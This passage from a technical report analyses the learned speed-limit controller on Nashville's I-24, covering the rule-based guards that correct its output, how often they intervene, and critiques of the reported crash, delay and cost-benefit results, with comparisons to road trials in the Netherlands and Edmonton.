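Finally, it looks for any sign with a higher limit than both its neighbours and replaces that limit with

$$V''_i = \max(V'_{i-1},\ V'_{i+1}).$$

For this last formula, Zhang and colleagues used the minimum of the two neighbours in their 2024 paper and the maximum in their 2025 paper. This report uses the later version. For the sequence 30, 60, 50, the minimum gives 30, 30, 50, which keeps the limit at 30 for another half mile after drivers have left the slow traffic. The maximum gives 30, 50, 50, which is probably closer to the speed they are driving.

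The program applies local maximums after masking, so adjacent signs can differ by more than the 10 mph step. If masking leaves a sign at 60 mph but its local maximum is 55, the sign shows 55 while the next one upstream may still show 70, and drivers see a drop of 15 mph. This may be acceptable because the step rule covers only groups of signs that warn of slower traffic, not permanent changes in the limit.

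### One decision

Suppose the next sign downstream intends 40 mph, and traffic at this sign's sensor averages 43. The program proceeds as follows:

1. Masking removes 60 and 70, leaving 30, 40 and 50.
2. The policy picks 30.
3. The speed-matching guard rounds 43 up to 50. The step limit also allows 40 + 10 = 50, so the guard replaces 30 with 50.
4. The local maximum is 70, so the limit stays at 50.
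5. The next sign upstream has settled on 60. The limit of 50 is not higher than both neighbours, and the sign shows 50.

If the upstream sign had ended up at 30 instead, 50 would have been higher than the speeds on both neighbouring signs, and the last correction would have reduced it to 40.

The guard has an odd effect here, because picking a lower speed led to a higher limit. If the policy had picked 40 in step 2, the guard would not have changed it, and the sign would have shown 40. In this situation, picking 30 has the same effect as picking 50.

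"Safety guard" is a slightly misleading name, because in the example the speed-matching guard raised a limit by 20 mph on the approach to slower traffic. This guard is meant to keep limits easy to explain to drivers, which may help safety indirectly if drivers take believable signs more seriously.

The policy did not train with these guards. When it picked 30 in the simulator, the sign showed 30, but on I-24 the sign may show 50 for the same choice. Training with the guards in place would remove that difference, and the policy could learn which choices have no effect.

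### How often the guards step in

Zhang and colleagues counted the corrections among 34 million decisions from 8 March to 8 September 2024. The table gives the average daily share of decisions in which the policy's choice stood and the share in which a guard changed it. The lower half excludes signs with a maximum below 70 mph.

| Signs and period | Policy's choice stood | Speed matching | Local maximum | Single high sign |
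|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All signs** | | | | |
| Westbound, all day | 81.3% | 1.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% |
| Westbound, morning peak | 78.4% | 7.3% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Eastbound, all day | 87.4% | 2.6% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Eastbound, afternoon peak | 84.4% | 12.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| **Only signs with a 70 mph maximum** | | | | |
| Westbound, all day | 98.4% | 1.3% | – | 0.3% |
| Westbound, morning peak | 93.0% | 5.2% | – | 1.8% |
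| Eastbound, all day | 97.6% | 2.1% | – | 0.3% |
| Eastbound, afternoon peak | 86.5% | 11.7% | – | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figure is that the policy operates "up to 98% of the time". This is the westbound all-day figure, and it excludes the six signs nearest downtown Nashville, where the maximum is lower. Including them reduces the share to 81.3%. The two figures imply that the policy's choice took effect at those six signs only 1 or 2% of the time over the whole day, and about 10% of the time in the morning peak.

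Leaving those signs out is fair when judging whether the policy makes sensible choices, because most of the corrections there just lower 70 to 65 or 55 when the road is clear. Including them better shows how well one shared network suits a road with different limits. It is less clear how many eastbound signs the lower half of the table omits, because the 2024 paper lists four with a lower maximum and the 2025 paper lists six.

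The all-day averages also include the night, when the right limit is nearly always 70 and a program that always chose 70 would rarely need correcting. If the peak lasts four hours, the westbound figures imply that guards corrected 7% of choices during the peak and about 0.5% during the rest of the day. For the 28 westbound signs with a 70 mph maximum, that is roughly 940 corrections each morning, nearly three-quarters of the day's total. In the eastbound peak, the guards changed more than one choice in eight.

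The policy needs the most correction when traffic is changing. Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe one April morning when the masked policy produced a smooth series of steps by itself where drivers approached a queue from free-flowing traffic. The guards were still necessary where drivers left a queue or moved from one patch of congestion into another. This fits the design, since the training reward focused on warning drivers approaching a queue, and no mask blocks limits that are too low.

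The table attributes masked choices to the policy. In the earlier example, where the network ranked 70 far above the other speeds and the mask led to 50, the decision would appear in the policy's column. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often masking changed the choice, so the share of limits that match the network's top choice before masking is unknown. That share must be lower than the table suggests, perhaps by a lot upstream of queues, where the mask removes the most options.

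In the first seven weeks, the policy's choice stood 93.1% of the time in the westbound peak and 86.6% in the eastbound peak, almost the same as over the full six months. Changes in traffic from spring to late summer therefore don't seem to have made the policy less compatible with the rules.

### What the rules cost

The speed-matching rule excludes some designs for dissolving waves, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Those designs slow vehicles that are still moving freely, so they must post limits well below the current speed of traffic, which the rule forbids.

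Suppose a wave has lowered one sign to 30, while traffic upstream is still moving at 65. A policy trained to dissolve waves also picks 30 for the next four signs upstream, to slow vehicles over about two miles. The guard changes these to 40, 50, 60 and 70, so that each sign is 10 above the next one downstream. Drivers get an ordinary queue warning, and traffic two miles back continues at full speed.

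The published code has a loophole. If the policy picked 40 mph for all four signs, neither the mask nor the speed-matching guard would change anything, although a 40 mph limit in 65 mph traffic clearly violates the requirement. The control-room software checks the limits again, and the state tests each release before it goes live, so such a policy probably wouldn't stay in service for long.

The same problem affects controllers that hold vehicles back to keep a bottleneck from breaking down, because they have to act while traffic is still moving fast. Some of the largest savings in simulation may depend on acting this early. An agency with a strict speed-matching rule could not use such a controller as designed, however accurate the simulator was.

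The harm this rule does on I-24 depends on compliance, because low limits hold back little traffic if few drivers obey them. FHWA's guidance for temporary zones warns that drivers slow down only if they clearly see a need to. Drivers on an open road, with the wave still out of sight, have little reason to obey a low limit. The rule may therefore do little harm on I-24, and considerably more on a road where cameras enforce the limit.

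Speed matching may also help keep drivers responsive to warnings. Caltrans' *Chapter 2L. Changeable Message Signs* (2026), California's version of the national chapter, cautions that drivers respond less to electronic signs after repeatedly seeing messages that seem irrelevant. Drivers who often saw a limit of 40 for no visible reason might ignore the next one, even if it was posted for a stationary queue. Neither I-24 paper tests this, but it is a better argument for the rule than ease of explanation alone.

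### What the network adds

Zhang and colleagues take the low correction rates as evidence that a policy trained in simulation can work on a real road when guards constrain its output. The guards solve a problem that might otherwise have stopped the project. Nobody can easily prove that a neural network will behave well for every possible input, but engineers can check a few lines of code that, for example, keep each limit within the local maximum whatever the network outputs. The researchers can also retrain the network without rechecking that code. This makes a learned controller much easier to accept for an agency that would have to answer for a bad limit.

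The rules, rather than the network, may determine most of what drivers see. Once one sign shows 30, masking guarantees that the intended speeds at the next three signs upstream are at most 40, 50 and 60, even if the network would otherwise select 70 for all of them. The system's most visible feature, the smooth stepwise reduction in speed toward a queue, would appear with almost any network.

The speed-matching formula also supports this reading. If engineers replaced the network with a program that always picks 30, the guard would turn each 30 into the measured speed, rounded up to the next multiple of 10 and limited to 10 mph above the next sign downstream. On a clear road with traffic at 68 mph, the signs would show 70. In a queue moving at 20 mph, they would show 30, and the signs upstream of the queue would step up through 40, 50 and 60. This would be a complete speed-limit controller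 with no learning, similar to the rule I-24 used before.

For a given limit downstream, the posted limit can differ from this simple controller's only when the network selects 40, 50 or 60, or selects 70 in light traffic. If it selects 30, the guard applies the same formula to both. If it selects 70 in dense traffic, the posted limit is also the same, because masking allows 70 only when the downstream sign's intended limit is at least 60. When the network selects 30 in a queue and the sign shows 30, the table counts a success for the policy, even though the guard would have posted 30 anyway.

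The network could still be useful. It receives occupancy as well as speed, so it could lower a limit when traffic is getting dense but has not yet slowed down. It could also keep the limit at 70 when a few slow trucks pull down the average speed at night, where the simple controller would post 60. Whether it does either often enough to matter has to be measured, and the correction rates don't measure it. The network would never be corrected if it only duplicated the guards' choices, and it might be corrected often if it anticipated queues, because it would pick low limits while traffic was still fast.

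The researchers ran the old I-24 rule on live data alongside the policy, without connecting the rule to the signs, and the rule gave correct warnings less often. This is some evidence for the new system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the neural network, because the old rule had its own thresholds and waiting times. A better hand-written rule might have closed part of the gap.

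A direct test would run the deployed code twice on the same sensor data, once with the network and once with the program that always picks 30. Other researchers could start with the published code and its one morning of recorded data. They should compare the limits only during the peak and near queues, since the two versions would agree almost all the time on a clear road. If they also agreed near queues, the guards and the mask would be determining nearly all the posted limits, and an agency could post the same limits with a much simpler program. If they differed, researchers could then check which version had posted the lower limit before traffic slowed down, and how often each had done so unnecessarily.

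Like any test on recorded traffic, this comparison could judge the warnings but not how drivers would react to different limits.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest distilling the policy, which means finding a simpler rule that reproduces its decisions. This should be feasible because the policy has only five inputs and five possible outputs. If each of the four sensor readings is divided into 20 bands, there are 800,000 combinations with the downstream limit, and a computer could list the network's choice for each. Engineers could then see where the network departs from the simple controller and judge whether those departures make sense. If a short rule captured them, the agency could post nearly the same limits without a neural network.

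## Measuring whether a controller works on an open road

Researchers can't run the same morning twice on a real road, once with a controller and once without it, as they can in a simulator. If traffic moves well on the day a new controller takes over, the reason may be the controller, dry weather, a school holiday or the absence of a crash. Researchers therefore have to estimate what would have happened without the controller, and their results depend heavily on how they make that estimate.

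In November 2023, the Tennessee Department of Transportation compared the first two months of electronic speed limits on I-24 with the same weeks of 2022. Crashes fell by 25%, from 272 to 204, although traffic grew by 15%. Delay fell by 16%, but this was measured by comparing July, when schools are closed, with May. Researchers later counted crashes over a full year, using different records, and found that the total had hardly changed.

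### Building a comparison

The simplest design compares the road before and after the controller starts, but it counts anything else that changed in the meantime as part of the controller's effect. On I-24, the signals that close individual lanes started operating on the same day as the speed limits, so crash counts reflect the combined effect of both. A subtler problem is regression to the mean. If a road averages 500 crashes a year and the agency acts after a year with 550, the number will probably fall whatever the agency does.

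Crashes are also rare enough for chance to affect the comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction, an evaluator needs about 1,400 crashes in each of the before and after periods, even if nothing else changes. The main I-24 analysis counted about 500 a year, so an evaluator would need almost three years of data for each period. The Tennessee Department of Transportation also considers three years for each period ideal, but it generally had two and a half years before and one and a half after.

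A control corridor, a similar road without the controller, helps to remove trends that affect the whole region. If $\bar y$ is the average outcome on the treated road $T$ or the control road $C$, the estimated effect is

$$\hat\tau = (\bar y_{T,\text{after}}-\bar y_{T,\text{before}})-(\bar y_{C,\text{after}}-\bar y_{C,\text{before}}).$$

Comparing the change on the controlled road with the change on another road correctly measures the controller's effect only if both roads would have changed by the same amount without the controller. The local economy may be different around a distant road, while a parallel road nearby may receive drivers who are avoiding the controller's signs.

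The agency could also switch between two controllers on the same road, choosing at random which one runs in each period. Population growth and the seasons then affect both about equally. The main difficulty is carry-over, because a controller that takes over at 8:00 starts with the queue that formed under the other one. Researchers can discard the data from just after each switch, but westbound congestion on I-24 often lasts only from 6:30 to 9:00, so little of a morning would remain. Using one controller for the whole day avoids this because the road clears overnight.

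Drivers' habits can still carry over. Someone who saw a pointless 40 mph limit on Monday may ignore a useful one on Tuesday. Switching by week gives drivers more time to adjust, but leaves fewer periods to compare. If daily average travel time has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of days needed under each controller to detect a difference $d$ is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{d^2}.$$

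With a standard deviation of 4 minutes, detecting a 2-minute difference takes 64 days per controller, and detecting a 1-minute difference takes 256 days, about a year of weekdays.

The state did not want to deprive the public of the system's possible benefits, so it ruled out switching the signs off for an experiment. That objection is reasonable for a trial with blank signs but weaker for one that alternates the learned policy with the old rule. Drivers in an alternating trial would have had variable limits every day, and in March 2024 nobody had road data showing which controller prevented more crashes. None of the published I-24 evaluations alternated the two controllers.

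### Correct warnings on 15 mornings

Researchers can evaluate a controller's warnings in an open-loop test without showing them to drivers, so they can compare two controllers on the same traffic at the same time. Zhang and colleagues compared a learned policy with the old rule this way on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, from 6 to 10 a.m., at seven westbound signs. The learned policy controlled the signs, while the old rule ran in open loop on the same radar data.

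The researchers evaluated both controllers using data from the roadside cameras that had recorded the 100-vehicle test. From this data they built a map of traffic speed for each lane, with a value every 4 seconds and every 0.02 miles. They then sent an imaginary vehicle through the map every 15 seconds in each lane and recorded what the signs showed as it passed.

When a vehicle dropped below 30 mph between two signs, the warning counted as correct only if the upstream sign showed 30. A 30 counted as a false warning if the vehicle never slowed to 40 mph or less before the next sign. The rates of correct and false warnings have to be read together, because a sign that always showed 30 would never miss a queue but would give false warnings whenever traffic was moving freely.

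| Controller | Data it received | Data used to judge it | Correct warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned policy | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Old rule | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned policy | Cameras, average of all lanes | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned policy | Cameras, each lane separately | Cameras | 96.1% | 1.6% |

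The learned policy missed 11.4% of the warnings that were due, compared with 25.6% for the old rule, and gave false warnings at almost the same rate. This is the best evidence that the new system improved on the old one, because differences in weather and demand cannot explain the lower miss rate.

The test is still narrow. Thousands of imaginary vehicles encountered the same few waves, so the effective sample is closer to 15 mornings than to the number of vehicles, and Zhang and colleagues give no margin of error. The test also counts only limits of 30 mph, so a sign showing 40 to a driver about to meet traffic at 25 mph is scored as a miss, although it gives some warning. And the test measures only what the signs displayed, so it can't show whether anyone slowed down.

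### Why the radar score was too high

The policy appeared to miss only 2% of due warnings when judged by radar. But it receives 30-second radar averages that the system smooths again over 90 seconds, and a short wave can disappear in either step.

Suppose traffic at a radar unit slows from 50 mph to 20 mph for 15 seconds, with vehicles passing at a constant rate. The 30-second report gives 35 mph and the 90-second average gives 45 mph, so neither warrants posting 30 mph. An evaluator using the radar reports finds no speed below 30 mph, concludes that no warning was due, and doesn't penalize the policy. An evaluator using the camera data finds a vehicle traveling at 20 mph and counts a missed warning.

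The false-warning rate was higher with radar, at 8.0% instead of 1.6%, because of the same blind spot. Some drivers who saw a 30 did meet slow traffic, but it was too brief or too local for the radar to show. The radar data therefore overstated both how well the policy found queues and how often it gave false warnings. Any agency that evaluates a controller with the controller's own sensors risks the same mistake.

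The test also roughly measures how much poor sensor data reduced the policy's accuracy. When the researchers replaced the radar speeds with camera speeds averaged over all lanes, correct warnings rose from 88.6% to 94.0%. Almost half of the missed warnings were therefore due to coarse data rather than to the policy's decisions. Separate limits for each lane would have added another two percentage points, but the state requires the same limit in every lane. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the detailed speeds from the radar data, which would be cheaper than adding cameras.

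### Response to unusual congestion

Zhang and colleagues also measured how fast the signs reacted to congestion outside the daily pattern, such as a queue behind a crash. They marked 546 such events by hand on radar maps from 1 January to 20 June 2024. The old rule took 2.15 minutes on average to respond. The learned policy reportedly cut this by 75%, which implies an average of about 32 seconds, roughly one decision interval.

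With hundreds of events, chance is unlikely to explain this gap. But the delay was measured from when the congestion appeared on the radar map, and the policy used the same radar. If a crash happened between two radar units and its queue took two minutes to reach one of them, the measured delay leaves out those two minutes. The figures are good for comparing the two controllers, which had the same sensors, but they understate the time between a crash and the first warning.

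The control room logged 337 of the 546 events, on average more than nine minutes after they began. Speed-limit signs that react within a minute can therefore warn approaching drivers well before an operator knows about the problem. For the first ten weeks of the period, however, the learned policy ran in open loop, so its fast responses did not warn any drivers.

### The claim of 26% fewer crashes

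In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues credit the speed-limit system with a 26% reduction in the crash rate. They compared the year before the signs went live on 20 June 2023 with the year after, and grouped crashes by whether the nearest sign was active, meaning it showed a limit below its maximum. For the year before, they ran old radar data through the algorithm to determine when the signs would have been active.

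Crashes with active signs fell by 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, while crashes with inactive signs rose by 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5. The 26% appears to come from adding these two percentages, and no group of crashes fell by that much. Total crashes barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month. Traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5%.

To see how much of this could be chance, assume that crashes are independent events, so that the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. For $n_0$ crashes before and $n_1$ after, an approximate 95% interval for the logarithm of their ratio is

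$$\ln\frac{n_1}{n_0} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}}.$$

Multiplying the monthly figures by 12 gives these results:

| Crashes | Year before | Year after | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs active | 221 | 190 | −14% | −29% to +4% |
| Signs inactive | 283 | 318 | +12% | −4% to +32% |
| All | 504 | 508 | +1% | −11% to +14% |

Neither change is clearly different from zero on its own. Using crashes with inactive signs as a baseline is better than adding the two changes. If those crashes show how the risk on I-24 was changing anyway, crashes with active signs should also have risen by 12%. They were 23% below that level, with an interval from −40% to −2%. The interval barely excludes zero, and real crash counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, because bad weather causes many crashes at once. If the variance were 15% higher than predicted, the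 interval would include zero.

The comparison also depends on sorting the crashes correctly. If about 31 crashes, or 6% of the year's total, moved from the active group to the inactive one for technical reasons, nearly the whole pattern would appear without any change in safety. For example, the signs followed the slower old rule most of the time in the year after, so they may have been inactive when a faster algorithm would already have lowered the limit. Zhang and colleagues do not say which algorithm they used to reconstruct the year before.

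The sensors changed too. In *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, a University of Tennessee study for the state, Gu and Han (2025) found that the old radar units often reported speeds far from those of GPS-equipped vehicles. The state began replacing these units and adding new ones in March 2023, so most of the data for the year before comes from the older equipment.

Zhang and colleagues counted only crashes that caused visible congestion and appeared in the control room's records. According to the Tennessee Department of Transportation, those records contained just 56% of the crashes that cameras detected over about five months. The state also reports that the control room's detection rate rose by 7% after the signs went live. Better detection would make the year after look worse than it was, especially for inactive signs. When a crash happens in free-flowing traffic,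 the sign is inactive, but its posted speed drops once a queue forms. The drop alerts the operators, who then log a crash they might once have missed.

Neighbouring roads provide some evidence that crashes on I-24 would have increased without the signs. Over the same period, crashes rose by about 19% on I-65 south of Nashville and about 9% on I-40 to the east. I-24 had about 15% fewer crashes than it would have had if it had followed the I-65 trend, and about 8% fewer than if it had followed the I-40 trend. An effect of that size is plausible, but the estimate nearly doubles when I-65 is used as the control road instead of I-40.

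The learned policy controlled the signs for only 104 of the 366 days in the year after, or 28%, so any effect came mostly from the signs themselves and the older rules. Zhang and colleagues pooled data from the two controllers to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal differences, and they call the results preliminary.

Later summaries reported the result differently. The anniversary notice from CPS-VO lists the 14% decrease and the 12% increase separately and omits the 26%. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation reported a 14% reduction in crashes on the I-24 corridor in a headline that didn't say the figure applied only when the signs were active. A reader would take 14% as the change in all crashes, but that change was close to zero.

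### Secondary crashes

A secondary crash happens because of an earlier one, typically when a driver runs into the resulting queue. Warning signs should be most useful for preventing these crashes. Zhang and colleagues report that secondary crashes fell by half, from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. Under the same Poisson assumption, the reduction is between 28% and 65%, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

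The definition of a secondary crash is a bigger source of uncertainty. Studies usually count crashes within one or two miles upstream and between 15 minutes and two hours after the first crash, according to *Real-time Secondary Crash Likelihood Prediction Excluding Post Primary Crash Features* (2026). Zhang and colleagues do not state their thresholds. Gu and Han counted a crash as secondary if it happened within two miles of an earlier crash that workers had not yet cleared. They found 97 secondary crashes in the last fiscal year before the signs and 78 in the first year with them, a fall of 20% instead of 50%.

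The next year is more relevant to the learned policy, which controlled the signs from July 2024 to June 2025, without interruption as far as the records show. Gu and Han counted 96 secondary crashes in those 12 months, almost the same as in the last year without signs. The number fell from 213 in the two years before the signs to 174 in the two years after, a drop of 18%, with a Poisson interval from about zero to 33%. Gu and Han give 13.8% in their summary, which does not match these counts. They also write there that the share of crashes that were secondary fell from 7.72% to 6.61%, but both figures come from years before the signs. In the two years after, the share was 5.19% and 6.22%.

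Faster clearance may have contributed. The state reports that the average time to clear an incident fell by 20%, from 333 to 267 minutes. Removing a crash sooner leaves less time for someone to hit the queue, which is a real benefit, though the speed limits didn't necessarily cause it. Faster clearance also shortens the period in which Gu and Han's method counts another crash as secondary.

### Evaluations with longer records

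The state's final report groups police-recorded crashes by the controller in use. It compares each period with the average for the same dates in two earlier years.

| Period | Controller | Baseline crashes | Actual crashes | Change | Change in rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June to 17 September 2023 | Old rule | 448 | 369 | −18% | −17% |
| 18 September 2023 to 29 February 2024 | Rule in the new software | 827 | 822 | −1% | 0% |
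| 9 March to 31 December 2024 | Learned policy | 1,528 | 1,283 | −16% | −23% |

The last row covers the learned policy alone. Rear-end crashes fell from 662 to 510, which is encouraging because a queue warning is mainly meant to prevent them. But under the old rule, total crashes fell just as much during the first summer, and there was no improvement in autumn and winter. Because crashes vary this much under similar rules, the difference between periods cannot show how much the policy added.

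The table also doesn't include a control road. The state used neighbouring roads to calculate the project's financial benefit, but not to assess each period separately. The state reports that the cost of crashes rose by 14% under the learned policy and attributes this mainly to serious injuries. But three more serious-injury crashes would account for less than $4 million of the $32 million increase at the state's prices for crashes, and fatal crashes fell from nine to eight.

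Gu and Han's crash analysis has a better design. They used parts of I-40 and I-65 near Nashville as control roads and compared two years before with two years after. Their model assumes that the number of crashes on road section $i$ in year $t$ follows

$$Y_{i,t} \sim \text{Poisson}(\delta_i \lambda_{i,t}), \qquad \ln \lambda_{i,t} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + \beta_2 t,$$

where $x_i$ measures traffic and $\delta_i$ allows for risks specific to that section, such as an awkward merge. The model predicts how many crashes I-24 would have had without the signs, and the estimated effect is the difference between that prediction and the actual count. Including $\delta_i$ makes the model less likely to mistake one unusually bad year for the normal level.

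The prediction was 1,314 rear-end crashes, and 1,130 occurred, a reduction of 14%. Random variation in the actual count is about 5 percentage points either way, so this is the strongest crash result from I-24, although the table gives no uncertainty for the prediction. Crashes with minor injuries were 10% below the prediction, and those with property damage only were 4% below. Summed across the severity categories, crashes were about 6% below the prediction.

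*A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026) reports 9% fewer rear-end crashes in Virginia, relative to the amount of traffic. An effect of about 10% seems more believable for I-24 than one of 25%.

Some of Gu and Han's crash numbers need checking. They report an 18% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but their table lists 34 when 29 were predicted. The percentage is correct only if the actual number was 24. The raw number of crashes fell by 15% in the counts by severity but rose by 3% in the table on secondary crashes. The tables may cover different stretches of road or use different records.

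Travel time did not improve. In the westbound peak, the average trip took 29.7 minutes in the last year before the signs, 32.5 in the first year with them and 31.4 in the second. Peak delay per mile rose by about 41%, and congestion started about 20 minutes earlier. Gu and Han argue that the signs slowed a trend that had been adding about three minutes a year. That is possible, but traffic also grew, and they used no control road for travel time. The state interprets a 5% fall in average westbound speed as evidence that drivers were obeying the limits, but heavier congestion would also lower the average.

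The two evaluations also disagree about how much the project returns for each dollar spent. The state estimates $4.98, and Gu and Han estimate $1.13. The state puts the annual savings from fewer crashes at $29.8 million, compared with Gu and Han's $10.7 million. The evaluations also assume different lifespans and discount rates.

### Measures that do not match

To calculate what a policy loses between simulator and road, researchers need the same measure in both places. For the I-24 policy, the published measures differ:

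| Subject | Simulator | I-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Speed variation between neighbouring signs | Correct warnings, response time, crashes |
| Congestion | Greatest total length of road below 35 mph | Travel time, delay, average maximum queue from each interchange |
| Compliance | Share of drivers set to obey the limit | Share of 30-second intervals with speeds near or below the limit |
| Baseline | No control, or the old rule, with the same simulated demand | Earlier years, or the old rule in open loop |

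The 63% reduction in simulated speed variation therefore has no equivalent measurement from the road, and it can't be meaningfully compared with the 14% reduction in crashes. Queue length is the closest to a common measure. The state found almost no change in average maximum queues under the learned policy, but it used 2021 and 2022 as its baseline, when there was less traffic, and defined a queue differently.

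Measured compliance can be high even when few drivers respond to the signs. Gu and Han found that more than 80% of intervals in one of the middle lanes were typically compliant, and nearly all in the slow lane. This does not contradict the simulator's assumption that 5% of drivers obey, because when a queue is moving at 20 mph under a limit of 30, every interval counts as compliant even though nobody is slowing down because of the sign. To isolate the sign's effect, a researcher would need to compare similar traffic under different limits.

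Part of the mismatch would be easy to fix. The researchers could calculate the rate of correct warnings in the simulator, using the camera test's definition, and compare it with that test's 88.6%. They could also calculate speed variation from the road's radar data. Neither calculation would measure the effect on crashes, but the first would show how much the policy's performance on its main task differs between the simulator and the road.

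### How much delay speed control could remove

A model from August 2026 gives a far more optimistic picture of what speed control could achieve. Raghavan, Ramirez-Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable*, define "controllable congestion" as the share of delay that ideal speed control could remove:

$$C = \frac{J_{\text{hist}}-J^*}{J_{\text{hist}}},$$

where $J_{\text{hist}}$ is the total delay without control and $J^*$ the lowest delay that any sequence of speed limits can achieve. They calibrated METANET, the macroscopic traffic model, to a 5.6 km stretch of I-24 between 8 and 9 a.m. on ten weekdays in November and December 2022, before the signs went live. A program then searched for the best limits over roughly the next eight minutes, applied the first 50 seconds of the plan and searched again.

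Two of the days fell on the Thanksgiving holiday and had almost no congestion. On the other eight, ideal control removed 1,234 of 2,107 vehicle-hours of delay, or 58.5%, though the share ranged from 17% to 89% from day to day. Vehicles spent nearly the same total time on the road on 28 November and 2 December, yet control could remove 35% of the delay on 28 November and 86% on 2 December. The same controller could therefore look poor or excellent depending on which of those two mornings it was tested.

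The model assumes that every driver obeys. The program is given the number of arriving vehicles in advance, and it uses the same model to plan and to calculate the result. Raghavan and colleagues present the estimated saving as a planning benchmark, not a forecast for a real controller. On 1 December, the estimated saving was 10% of total travel time, while the calibrated model's error in total travel time was 12%.

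They also tested operating constraints on one of the mornings. Control could remove 65% of the delay if speed limits changed every 10 seconds, 61% if they changed every minute and 40% if they changed every two minutes. The real signs update every 30 seconds, which should reduce the benefit only slightly. A minimum speed limit of 50 km/h, close to the 30 mph used on I-24, made almost no difference. Allowing only very small differences in speed limit between neighbouring road segments lowered the share of delay that control could remove by 27 percentage points, but I-24's limit of 10 mph per half mile is much less strict than the tightest setting they tried.

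The study did not test I-24's speed-matching rule, which would prevent much of the early slowing that saves time in the model. Even if drivers complied and the forecast were perfect, the deployed system could probably achieve only a small part of the 58.5%.

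## Other road trials of advanced traffic control

Very few controllers that predict traffic or plan ahead have run on an open freeway, with or without learning. Most speed-limit systems on real freeways follow simple rules. Wang, Seraj and colleagues wrote in *Implementation of Variable Speed Limits* (2016) that they knew of only one earlier road test of speed limits based on a traffic model, on the A12 freeway in the Netherlands. That test is also the only one on a real road in the list of wave-suppression strategies by He and colleagues.

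### Dissolving waves on the A12

The algorithm on the A12, called SPECIALIST, involves no learning. Hegyi and Hoogendoorn, in *Dynamic speed limit control to resolve shock waves on freeways*, report a test from September 2009 to February 2010 on 14 km of three-lane freeway. When speed fell to 50 km/h and flow to 1,500 vehicles per hour per lane, the program treated this as a stop-and-go wave and calculated whether lower limits upstream could dissolve it. If so, the signs showed 60 km/h, with limits of 100 and 80 km/h leading down to it.

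The calculation uses the speed at which the boundary between two kinds of traffic moves along the road. If they have flows $q_1$ and $q_2$ and densities $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, that speed is

$$w = \frac{q_1 - q_2}{\rho_1 - \rho_2}.$$

Suppose traffic on both sides of a wave moves at 100 km/h with 18 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, a flow of 1,800 vehicles per hour. Inside the wave, the density is 100 vehicles per kilometre and the flow is 324 vehicles per hour. Both ends of the wave then move upstream at 18 km/h, so its length stays the same. If all drivers upstream slow to 60 km/h, their density cannot change immediately, so their flow drops to 1,080 vehicles per hour. The tail of the wave then moves upstream at 9.2 km/h while the head continues at 18 km/h, so a wave 1 km long disappears in about seven minutes.

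The signs have to slow nearly 8 km of traffic to dissolve that wave, so the test needed a long road with gantries (more than 20, according to He and colleagues). It also needed an agency willing to post 60 km/h where traffic was flowing freely, a limit that the speed-matching rule on I-24 would forbid.

In 149 days, the system intervened 242 times. Only 115 interventions targeted real stop-and-go waves, and 77% of those waves disappeared. The other 127 targeted queues from on-ramps, crashes and snowploughs, because the program had to act before it could determine whether a jam was moving upstream. Of these jams, 41% disappeared, but the average time saved was only 2 vehicle-hours, compared with 35 for the waves. The method was not designed for such jams, so many of them probably cleared by themselves, and some of the waves may have too.

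The saving of 35 vehicle-hours also depends on assumptions. Hegyi and Hoogendoorn had no uncontrolled waves for comparison, so they assumed, based on earlier studies of the same road, that each jam would have lasted an hour and let through 1,500 vehicles per hour per lane. If the true flow had been 1,600, the three lanes would have let through 300 more vehicles per hour without control. Over a 20-minute intervention, that would reduce the saving by about 17 vehicle-hours, or roughly half.

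The engineers chose the first settings from recorded data and simulations, then changed them three times during the test. They first allowed 28 vehicles per kilometre per lane in the slowed traffic, and each intervention caused an average of 0.33 new jams upstream. Lowering the density to 26 cut this to 0.07 by the end. This 7% difference in density, which is well within the error of many calibrated simulations, separated stable traffic from unstable traffic. The last change of settings let the system intervene more often, but it also came with more new jams downstream. Counting upstream and downstream jams together, new jams fell from 0.34 to 0.22 per intervention.

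Under the 60 km/h limit, drivers averaged 83 km/h in the traffic that had to slow first and 75 km/h in the denser traffic behind it. If traffic slowed only to 83 km/h, the wave in the example would shrink less than half as fast as it would at 60 km/h. The test shows that speed limits can work with partial compliance, at least on a Dutch freeway where most drivers slowed somewhat.

SPECIALIST does not suit every road. He and colleagues point out that it relies on the capacity drop, which they expect only at isolated waves with dense but free-flowing traffic on both sides. Many of the waves researchers have recorded worldwide follow closely behind one another. SPECIALIST also fixes its whole plan when it detects a wave and cannot revise it if traffic develops differently.

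### Predicted speeds in Edmonton

Wang and colleagues tested a controller that tries to act before congestion forms. It ran in August and early September 2015 on Whitemud Drive, an urban freeway in Edmonton, Canada. Each minute, the program used a version of METANET to predict the next five minutes of traffic under different sequences of speeds. It picked the sequence with the lowest value of

$$J = \alpha_1\,\text{TTT} - \alpha_2\,\text{TTD},$$

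where TTT is the total time that vehicles spend on the road, TTD the total distance they travel, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are weights. The distance term discourages the program from saving time simply by keeping vehicles off the modelled road. Five portable signs showed the speeds as advice, and an operator had to approve every change.

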